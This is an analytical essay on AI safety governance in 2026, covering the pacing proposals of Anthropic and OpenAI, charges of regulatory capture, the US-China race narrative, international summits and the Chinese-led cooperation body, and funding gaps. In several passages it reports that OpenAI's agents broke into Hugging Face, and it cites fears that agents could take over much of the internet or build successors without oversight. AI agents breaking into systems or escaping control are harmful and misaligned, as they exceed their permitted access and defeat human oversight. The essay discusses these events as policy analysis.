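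The companies withhold the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of their best models, most details of their training data and some of their evidence about risk. Amodei's September essay links to a redacted version of Anthropic's risk report for August 2026. Secrecy can be a precaution, since a full description of a filter for dangerous requests would help people evade it. But outsiders cannot easily tell such a precaution from an attempt to protect a product. Anthropic has tried to address this by giving six staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access like that of its own employees. The company explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

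Chinese developers often give away models that American companies would sell. In *Nature* in 2025, Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek described how they trained R1, a reasoning model that anyone can download, and reported safety tests. They rated R1's safety as moderate on its own and higher with a separate system for controlling risky exchanges. People who run R1 on their own computers have to supply such a system themselves, so DeepSeek shared the model's capabilities more fully than its safeguards. Chinese institutions have also shared safety methods. In 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, which includes thresholds at which a developer should act.

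Companies also disagree about whether sharing models makes the world safer. Anthropic did not sign a July 2026 letter supporting models with downloadable weights. According to Willison (2026), it replied that it had never sought a ban on them, but warned that they could be misused in cyberattacks and biological attacks. It also called for a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of someone else's. TokenFeed's *Anthropic Warns Washington Win the AI Race or Lose the Ending* reports that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, and that the Frontier Model Forum has also condemned the practice. Copied models may lack the original's safeguards, but companies that sell access to closed models also have a commercial reason to oppose copying.

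### The pacing proposals of 2026

The idea that developers might slow down together predates the proposals of 2026. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett described a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops certain work and notifies the other developers, who stop related work too. They all resume once adequate precautions are in place. The paper covers several versions, from voluntary pauses under public pressure to pauses required by law.

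In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It had disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without much human oversight. Anthropic did not offer to pause alone. It said this "would change who the front-runner is" without bringing about the wider deliberation the world lacked, as quoted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary with the same title as Amodei's September essay.

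Employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July. Of the 1,134 people who had signed by that day, 533 worked for Anthropic, 330 for OpenAI, 191 for Google and 62 for Meta. They wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but they did not ask for a pause now. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and OpenAI expected that slowing development would become necessary "at some point in the future" (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

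Amodei was less patient in September, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet. Under his plan, Anthropic would immediately admit embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors working inside the company. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

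The other leading developers responded within hours, and the four biggest had endorsed a slower pace by the end of the day (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company was considering slowing down (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). OpenAI had already delayed its Astra model the previous week to strengthen its safeguards, which, unlike an endorsement, probably required some sacrifice.

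On 30 November Amodei proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and broader control of the pace. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*). The same day Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for global action.

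Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published a different plan that day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted AI companies to agree on how far the most capable systems may exceed people, and to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond human understanding. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that the two would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control to it.

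Such limits need a measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported a week earlier. A language model reads a text and gives a probability, *p*, to each word before seeing it. Over *n* words, perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that always gave the right word a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10. If it improved to one in five, its perplexity would fall to 5. An agreement could bar companies from going below a set perplexity until they had shown their safeguards were adequate.

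Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, can make it much better at writing software, for example, without making it better at predicting text. Kaplan therefore expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning. His objection is serious because a limit that companies can evade may create false confidence. Publishing the figures was still useful, since rivals cannot agree on a limit without knowing roughly how their models compare.

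The proposals differ in what they treat safety as:

| Proposal | Who would act | View of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | The US government, working with companies and other countries | Mainly a public good: tools that every developer could use |
| Amodei's three steps, September | Companies, then democracies, then rival states | A race to be managed, with the United States still ahead |
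| Amodei's five principles, November | Congress | A race to be managed by law, and a national interest |
| Altman and Brockman's limits, November | AI companies, by agreement | Mainly a public good: human control over the future |
| Kaplan's reply, December | AI companies, by comparing measurements | A race that needs a better speedometer |

These labels are approximate. Altman and Brockman say they look at AI through "commercial, national, and human" lenses, and only the third suggests a good that all people share. Amodei promised in September that pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI". This may win over American officials, but it gives Chinese officials a reason to see pacing as an attempt to keep China behind.

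### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", VandeHei and Allen report. The economist George Stigler set out the idea in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argues that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. A rule that costs every company the same amount can help large companies. An audit that costs $20 million a year takes 0.1% of revenue from a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% from one that earns $100 million.

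The AI industry's record gives reason for suspicion. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) describes AI executives who backed Trump's deregulation, then complained in June that his improvised controls were worse than anything Biden had proposed. They wanted predictable rules, which have commercial value to a company planning a product.

Critics from both parties distrust the companies but disagree about regulation. In September, David Sacks asked why companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, 2026). He also thought that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and that safety was the developers' own job (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). On the left, Noah wanted regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it (*There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very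 Wrong Way*, 2026).

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) made the most detailed criticism. Karpf accepted that Amodei was sincere but noted that each of the September proposals would benefit Anthropic, which already followed the practices it wanted for everyone. He also doubted that embedded evaluators would stay independent. If Anthropic paid them as well as its engineers, they would depend on its money, and if it paid them much less, they would soon apply for jobs there. He argued that bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. He thought a voluntary arrangement would look more like the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to expose Enron's fraud.

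The answer to Sacks is that a developer loses more money by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rivals. Suppose a 90-day delay costs a developer $2 billion if its rivals carry on, because customers leave, but only $200 million if they all wait. If waiting together saves each developer $500 million in expected accident losses, each gains $300 million overall. But each would gain more by carrying on while the others waited. An agreement without enforcement may therefore fail, and competition law may forbid it, since rivals that agree to limit their output can look like a cartel. Amodei acknowledged in September that some coordination was "legally challenging" without government support. By November he had concluded that only a law could ensure that everyone complied.

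The November plan has made Karpf's criticism partly outdated. A government that could block Anthropic's releases would have power that the company could not revoke. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei wrote that people should not trust large technology companies to regulate themselves. Mowshowitz quotes passages in which Amodei also opposes using federal law to stop states from adopting stricter rules or to protect companies from lawsuits. Companies seeking protection from competition and blame would be unlikely to take either position. Lawmakers can also spare small companies the heaviest duties. California's SB 53, a transparency law that took effect in 2026, places those duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

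Some of Anthropic's other requests fit the charge better. Tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation would hold back its competitors while placing little burden on Anthropic. They may still be good policies, since a rule can serve both a company and the public. Congress could reduce the risk of capture by having a public body choose and pay the evaluators and write the tests. This remains hypothetical for now. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's plan had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

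### How companies promoted a race with China

Several of the companies that now want a slower pace used to warn that slowing down would help China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives examples from nearly a decade:

- In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most tasks.) One official later concluded that he was making a sales pitch.
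- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones.
- In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill.
- In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's AI Action Plan, and in support of every policy it proposed.

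AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes the same argument being used in campaigns against a federal data protection law and antitrust reform. This is good evidence that companies promoted the narrative, often to avoid rules, but weaker evidence that they caused American policy. Transformer traces American fears to 2017, when China's government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. Defence officials had their own reasons to take that seriously, and some people who warned about China also believed what they said. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic, although the article criticises Amodei as well.

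The narrative could support opposite policies. Anthropic wanted tighter export controls on chips to keep China behind, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, argued that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Anthropic has also published two scenarios for 2028, arguing that democracies must lead because the leaders will shape the rules. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in one model would become military domination when energy, manufacturing and alliances also matter.

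Chinese developers do not seem to be in quite the same race. Leaders of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, but Transformer found that they had far less to spend. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Transformer that China's strategy of spreading AI through its economy suits strengths such as its industry and plentiful data. Transformer also noted that China's main plan for applying AI does not mention AGI, though this is less significant now that *Qiushi* has warned party officials about an intelligence explosion.

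Talk of a race can make cooperation harder on both sides. At the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the American plan's opening line about global dominance had made it very hard to argue for safeguards in China. Ng thinks the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy". According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, many people, particularly American policymakers and think-tank experts, describe the contest as zero-sum. This matters worldwide because American and Chinese companies are far ahead of all others in frontier AI.

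### What civil society groups want

Some groups want binding limits on the most dangerous work. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland and UN human rights chief, signed it. In September 2026 she and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that the world should govern AI as it has governed other global dangers, citing nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as precedents (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026). States control nuclear weapons mainly through restraint and inspection but fight disease mainly by supplying treatment and monitoring, and AI safety needs both approaches.

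*The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, from the Toda Peace Institute in Tokyo, defends a similar approach. It argues that rules are legitimate only if those who must obey them helped to shape them, and that the nuclear treaties were "designed for rivals as well as friends". On this view, democracies should not write AI rules first and present them to China afterwards, as Amodei's September plan might lead them to do. The institute acknowledges that verification may be harder for AI than for nuclear weapons, and notes that talks on inspecting biological research collapsed in 2001.

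In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, based in San Francisco, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because it warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster progress, and included Judea Pearl and Steven Pinker. People with such different aims could all blame Anthropic and still disagree about the remedy. The criticism of the dropped commitments is fair, but a company worried about AI's risks might still drop them if it believed, as Anthropic argues, that pausing alone would only change which company leads.

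Other groups care most about who can use and shape AI. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, argued in *Public AI* (2024) for publicly useful models, data and computing power as an alternative to dependence on a few companies. Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, has built some of what such a system needs. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto et al., 2020) describes how its members, including people without formal training, produced translation benchmarks for more than 30 African languages. This work is closer to a public good than most AI is, because anybody can reuse a published benchmark. Testers could also improve safety by using the same methods to check whether a model that behaves well in English also does so in Yoruba.

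Rights and accountability groups start with the people AI harms. Derechos Digitales, a Latin American organisation based in Chile, published Matías Valderrama's 2021 study of Alerta Niñez, a Chilean government system that scored children by their predicted risk of having their rights violated. Critics worry that such systems single out poor families, about whom the state holds the most data. A family in that position would want to know which agency gave the score, how to challenge it and who must correct a mistake, whether or not AI safety benefits the whole world.

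The three aims can conflict. Strict limits on releasing powerful models could prevent misuse but leave Masakhane's members dependent on foreign companies, while a public model could widen access and still violate someone's rights. Few organisations pursue only one aim, however. AI Now, for example, criticises the power of large companies and the harm their products do.

### Whether a shared good weakens a particular duty

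Many accountability campaigners would share Blomquist and colleagues' first doubt, that calling AI safety a public good may suggest that everyone is responsible for it and so make the few who create the danger less accountable. Companies can use the idea that way. Amodei writes that the risks depend on the choices of those who build AI and "the societies that govern it". This is true, but it also lets a company say after an accident that society should have regulated it better.

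The usual reply is that a shared benefit and a targeted duty are compatible. Everyone in a city breathes the same air, and the law still tells particular factories to clean their smoke. Liability can do the same for AI. Suppose that a safeguard costs a developer $20 million, and saves it $5 million in expected losses and everyone else $45 million. If courts made the developer pay a share *s* of the harm to others, it would gain by installing the safeguard when

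5 + 45*s* ≥ 20

or when *s* is at least one-third. The developer would not have to care about anybody else. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei accepts part of this duty. He thinks companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI laws.

Liability works badly for the largest disasters, the ones that make AI safety a global public good. A company worth $100 billion that caused $1 trillion of damage could pay at most a tenth of it. With *s* at 0.1, the safeguard would be worth only $9.5 million to the developer, which would again decline to pay for it. Victims in other countries may not be able to sue at all. Governments therefore need to impose duties in advance, such as testing before release, on developers that could cause such disasters. The White House Accord sets voluntary duties of this kind for six companies.

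Naming who is responsible is not enough to create a duty either. Sacks clearly holds developers responsible for safety, but he opposes the rules that would let anyone enforce that responsibility. Amodei describes the responsibility as shared but asks for a stricter duty, a law that would bind his own company. One example cannot establish the usual effect of describing responsibility as shared, but it shows that doing so does not necessarily weaken accountability.

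The doubt is more convincing about money. Markets underprovide public goods, so calling safety one strengthens the case for public funding, and taxpayers might end up paying for tests that a company should treat as a cost of doing business. Governments could avoid much of this by making developers pay to test their own models and spending public money on research that no developer would find profitable. The division will not always be clear, because a new way of testing one company's model may work on everyone's. A levy on the largest developers could fund the research in between, so that the companies creating most of the risk would pay for work that benefits the whole world.

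## Who has joined, voted and paid

Since 2023 governments have signed summit declarations, set up a UN scientific panel and a network of testing institutes, and founded one new organisation by treaty. Most of these place very few obligations on the countries that join. No treaty obliges states to pay for AI safety, and no government charges AI developers an international levy for it.

| Mechanism | Founding wording | Who joined | Who stayed out | Cost and legal force |
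|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Countries that Britain did not invite | No fee, not binding |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | 27 countries, including the US, and the EU | China, for reasons that remain unclear | No fee, not binding |
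| Network of AI safety institutes, November 2024 | A common technical understanding of safety risks | Nine countries, including the US, and the EU | China | Specialists' time, not binding |
| International AI Safety Report, January 2025 and February 2026 | A shared scientific account of AI's risks | About 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD | The US, from the second edition | An expert's time, no duties |
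| Paris statement, February 2025 | "Inclusive and sustainable" AI | About 60 countries, including China and India | The US and Britain | No fee, not binding |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, August 2025 | Evidence and discussion, without prescribing policy | Open to all UN members | The US opposes the panel | No separate fee, not binding |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | "AI for All" | 86 countries, including the US and China | No major AI power | No fee, not binding |
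| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | AI development in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction" | 38 countries, including China, Russia and Brazil | The US, India and the large Western democracies | A treaty, binding once in force |

### Declarations, votes and a change of president

The summits attracted more signatories as they moved away from safety, so the longer list is poor evidence of growing agreement about safety. At Bletchley Park in 2023, governments discussed the dangers of the most capable models. In Delhi, they discussed digital infrastructure and social inclusion, and 86 countries endorsed the result, according to Arab News' *Global AI governance at a crossroads*. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* describes a clear move from governance and safety towards innovation and national AI champions, with ethics and safety specialists increasingly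 meeting at side events.

The United States and Britain, two founders of the summit series, refused to sign the Paris statement, although it was no more binding than the one from Bletchley. Vice President Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech there. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. In Seoul the previous year, the Chinese government took part but did not sign the ministers' statement, although the Chinese company Zhipu AI signed separate safety commitments for developers.

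The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025 without a vote. Six months later, it voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's 40 members. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, although the panel may only summarise evidence about civilian AI and cannot tell governments what to do. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* lists similarly undemanding subjects for the Dialogue, including safe development, gaps in capacity and the compatibility of national rules.

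The United States also did not back the second International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, after supporting the first. But it stayed in the network of safety institutes, which was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Members compare methods for testing models, and American officials can use those methods at home without accepting another body's authority.

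### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation in Shanghai in July 2025 and called for a framework of rules with broad consensus, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). China's action plan, published the same day, also supported the planned UN panel and Dialogue, according to Digital Watch's *China issues action plan for global AI governance*.

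Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Eight more countries signed at the end of the month: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). Six of the eight signed through their diplomats in China, so joining did not require a minister to travel. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* that the total had reached 38 by 19 August.

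Governments that sign the agreement must still approve it at home. China's legislature did so on 6 November in a one-sentence decision. China was the first of the 38 to do so, and the organisation was not yet fully operational, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*. Ratification often takes a year or more, so the delay is not yet a sign that the other 37 are reluctant, though they have accepted few obligations so far.

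SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) explains that, under the agreement, a Council takes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The intellectual majority"), an opinion piece by Sytnik (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, adds that each member has one vote and that the organisation covers only civilian uses. The Council is to seek consensus and, if that fails, apparently decide by a two-thirds majority. China could therefore lose a vote, but it will probably have more influence than its single vote gives it, because it hosts the headquarters and can offer advanced models and training that most members lack.

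The organisation's three priorities are building AI capacity, matching countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN. Safety is among its aims, but none of the priorities involves testing frontier models or checking what their developers do. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) presents the organisation as a step towards making AI "an international public good that benefits all". The public good is again AI rather than AI safety.

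SESEC repeats a Chinese estimate that the first 37 members account for nearly half of the world's territory and population. Their share of the population is lower, at roughly 40%, or about 3.3 billion people, more than two-fifths of whom live in China.

### What governments have paid

The scientists in Venice did not specify what "significant fraction" of AI research and development spending should go to safety and verification. At an earlier meeting in the same series, at Ditchley Park in October 2023, participants called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and on governments to fund outside research in at least the same proportion.

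Nobody publishes a reliable world total for AI research and development. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, puts private AI investment in the United States at $110 billion. Investment differs from research spending, but the figure is a usable stand-in and probably a low one by now. A third of $110 billion is about $37 billion a year.

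Governments, companies and foundations have announced these sums for safety research and for wider access to AI:

| Commitment | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute, 2023 | £100 million over two years | National testing and research |
| Canada's AI safety institute, 2024 | C$50 million over five years | National testing and research |
| Alignment Project, led by Britain, 2025–26 | £27 million | Research grants in several countries |
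| AI Safety Fund, from developers and philanthropists, 2023 | More than $10 million | Research grants |
| Members of the safety institutes' network and a foundation, 2024 | More than $11 million | Research on AI-generated content |
| Current AI, launched at the Paris summit, 2025 | $400 million | AI in the public interest |
| Proposed UN Global Fund for AI, 2026 | $3 billion target | Skills, data and computing power |

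The first five rows, which concern safety, add up to roughly $220 million over several years. That is about 0.6% of what the Ditchley fraction would require in a single year. The three research funds, which come closest to what the scientists in Venice proposed, total less than $60 million. Wilkinson and colleagues also report that the EU set aside €1 billion to enforce and implement its AI Act. Even with that included, the total is below 4% of one year's target. Other governments also pay for safety research, and companies do not publish what they spend on it internally, so the real shortfall is smaller, but this uncounted spending would have to be very large to close it.

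Efforts to widen access to AI have larger funding targets. Current AI hopes to grow from $400 million to $2.5 billion over five years, and in Delhi, UN Secretary-General António Guterres named the $3 billion target for the Global Fund. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on capital investments in 2026. At that rate, they would spend $3 billion in about two days.

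China has pledged training rather than cash. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If the other 37 members of the new organisation shared all the places equally, each would get about 27 a year. That could make a big difference to a country as small as Dominica but hardly any to one as large as Indonesia.

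### Why governments take part

The simplest explanation for the long lists of signatories is that signing requires little. A government that signed the Delhi declaration gained a little goodwill and accepted no obligation. The network of institutes has only ten members, which must supply people able to test advanced models, though the comparison is imperfect because countries join by invitation. But this does not explain why the United States refused to sign the Paris statement, vote for the panel or back Bengio's second report, since none of these steps would have imposed an obligation.

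Domestic politics explains those refusals better. Under President Biden, the United States signed at Bletchley and Seoul and launched the network. Under President Trump, it repeatedly turned down mechanisms that would have required little of it. The scientific evidence of danger had not weakened, but the government's view of international bodies had changed. Since then, it has fairly consistently accepted technical work and vague declarations and rejected anything that could grow into an authority over American companies.

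Access to technology is a more likely motive for most developing countries, because the Chinese-led organisation promises training and introductions to suppliers. Some countries' choice of signatory fits this motive. Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) records that Brazil sent Esther Dweck, who is responsible for management and innovation in public services. Neither is a foreign minister or an official in charge of AI safety.

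Membership does not guarantee access to the technology, however. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* mentions public reports that Beijing was considering limits on exports of advanced Chinese models. *Indonesia's AI ambitions test US-China balancing act* (Yuniar, 2026) reports analysts' warnings that Indonesia might also lose access to American models and proprietary technology if it joined. That loss would be greater than any that comes from signing a summit declaration.

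Stanciuc reported in August that the American government was drafting a letter telling 35 countries that they could not belong to both the Chinese organisation and Pax Silica, the American coalition launched in December 2025. Wilkinson and colleagues describe Pax Silica as built on shared interests in supply chains and economic advantage rather than on democratic values. India and the United Arab Emirates have joined it, and neither is on SESEC's list of the Chinese organisation's first 37 members. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) suggests that security concerns and geopolitical ties kept India out of the Chinese organisation, and warns that India could lose influence over AI rules as a result.

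Alignment with a great power better predicts which countries have stayed out of the Chinese organisation than which have joined. No close American ally in Europe or East Asia is a member. But Kenya belongs to both it and the network of safety institutes, and Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya all signed the Bletchley Declaration. Shkurti Özdemir (2026), in *WAICO confronts Pax Silica*, argues that states are managing their dependencies, from minerals to legal norms, rather than choosing sides. This seems right for countries such as Kenya, because it is sensible for a government to take training from China and testing methods from Britain when it can't develop either itself.

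Public-good language does less to explain these patterns. Chinese leaders have linked the phrase to their organisation more firmly than anyone has linked it to another mechanism, but India still did not join. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which did not call AI or AI safety a public good and mentioned "the public good" only as something that scientific research should serve. Calling AI a public good may still have helped governments defend choices they had already made. A government that wants Chinese training but fears annoying Washington can say that it is supporting something for all humanity rather than joining a Chinese bloc. Confirming this would require private papers or interviews in which officials say so.

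### Similar words with different members

The Trump administration refused to sign the Paris summit's text but signed the Delhi summit's a year later, although both were non-binding and called for AI that includes everybody and shares its benefits. American officials had a diplomatic reason to be agreeable in Delhi that they did not have in Paris. India joined Pax Silica in the same week that it hosted the Delhi summit, while the Paris summit took place in the EU, whose technology rules American officials were attacking.

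In July 2025, the leaders of the ten countries that were then full BRICS members agreed on a statement that treated access to AI as something to share, much as the founding agreement of the Chinese organisation in Shanghai does. Seven of the ten are on SESEC's list, but India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates are not.

Resolutions with different wording have also sometimes drawn the same supporters. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese one on capacity building. Both passed by consensus, and the United States and China supported each other's resolutions, neither of which placed any obligations on them.

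The network of safety institutes is a closer comparison because the same mechanism has had two names. Its ten members stayed when it dropped "safety" from its title. The word may never have mattered much to them, or it may have mattered so much to the American government that the others gave it up to keep the United States in. Membership alone can't distinguish between these explanations, which have opposite implications for framing.

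### Why the lists cannot isolate the effect of framing

Suppose that of 100 states, 50 are keen on cooperation over AI and 50 are not. Of the keen states, 80% call AI safety a public good and 80% join a mechanism. Of the others, 20% do each. Suppose also that the phrase has no effect, so that within each group the states that use it are no more likely to join than those that don't. The results would be:

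| | Join | Stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Use the phrase | 34 | 16 |
| Do not use it | 16 | 34 |

States that use the phrase join 68% of the time, and other states join 32% of the time. The gap arises because keen governments are more likely both to use the phrase and to join, but an observer could easily conclude that the phrase itself more than doubles participation. Comparing keen states only with other keen states would correct the mistake, but nobody can measure a government's keenness directly, and its words and memberships are usually the best clues to it.

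Real negotiations are even harder to interpret, because diplomats choose the wording with particular signatories in mind. They soften a text until a reluctant government will accept it, or leave in a phrase they know a rival cannot accept. Membership and wording therefore influence each other. There are fewer than ten mechanisms, and most differ in host, date, cost and invitation list as well as wording, so no statistical adjustment can separate these causes.

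A better test would need a case where the wording changed for reasons unrelated to what governments wanted, and such cases are rare in diplomacy. The record can still rule out strong claims, such as that the phrase is enough to bring states in or that they will not cooperate without it. It cannot show whether the phrase influenced a particular ministry that was hesitant.

### Whether it will take a crisis

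Wilkinson and colleagues think that binding cooperation on AI is nearly impossible under present conditions, however its supporters describe it. The United States sees no reason to restrain its companies through a treaty when it can regulate them at home. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Middle powers want access to AI more than rules for it. Regulators lack the computing power and staff to check what companies tell them.

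They conclude that rapid progress may come only after a disaster makes inaction too damaging. A crisis shortens the time for decisions and weakens those who would normally block them. They cite the nuclear safety conventions adopted after the 1986 Chernobyl accident and the banking rules that followed the financial crisis of 2007–08. They do not want a crisis, and they treat the disjointed response to Covid-19 as a warning that one can also produce a poor response. The outcome depends on how people frame the event, who has legitimate authority, whether institutions for coordination already exist, and whether the main parties' incentives align.

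Framing therefore matters, but only to a limited extent. If people understand an incident as one company's failure, governments will deal with that company, whereas a wider range of responses becomes legitimate if people see a collective threat. A public-good framing might then do more after a crisis than before one, because incentives would already have changed.

The paper came out in March 2026, four months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in is a fair but small test of its argument. Some of what followed supports it. In September, Amodei cited the break-in as one reason for a slowdown, which the largest American developers endorsed. The same month, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and the US administration, which had dropped the word "safety", persuaded developers to sign the White House Accord. Wilkinson and colleagues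 had expected companies to resist costly rules, but by November Amodei was asking for a law that could stop Anthropic's own releases.

The timing does not prove that the break-in caused any of this. Amodei's other reason, that AI was speeding up its own development, would have worried him anyway. American and Chinese officials discussed AI alongside trade, and their leaders had a summit to prepare for. The new Chinese organisation gained most of its later members in the weeks around the break-in, but it had been in preparation for a year. It deals mainly with access to technology, so Togo is unlikely to have joined out of fear of runaway agents.

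The break-in also didn't produce the kind of agreement that the crisis argument predicts. Governments adopted two international conventions within five months of Chernobyl. About five months after the break-in, there was no treaty on AI safety, none of the mechanisms in the first table had gained enforcement powers, and Trump had repeated his opposition to global rules. Governments also disagreed about what sort of event it was. In *Qiushi*'s commentary, Zhong Yan blamed the American preference for leaving AI to the market. That explanation gives other countries a reason to reject the American model rather than join the United States in a common response.

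A defender of the argument can reply that the break-in was too small to count, because it did not kill anyone, freeze a banking system or shut down a power grid, the sorts of crisis Wilkinson and colleagues describe. This is reasonable, but it makes the argument hard to test, since any event that doesn't produce a treaty can be called too small afterwards. The safest conclusion from 2026 is that a frightening incident with limited damage can lead to voluntary commitments and new channels for talking. It is still unknown whether a much worse one would lead to binding rules.

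Governments could prepare for that possibility now. Chatham House recommends drafting agreements in advance and leaving enforcement, burden-sharing and sovereignty until governments approve the agreements and bring them into force. This would make the drafting much easier, and a government with a text ready could act while attention lasted. But frightened governments would then have to settle within weeks who pays, the question on which the record so far is weakest.

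## Surveys and message experiments on AI

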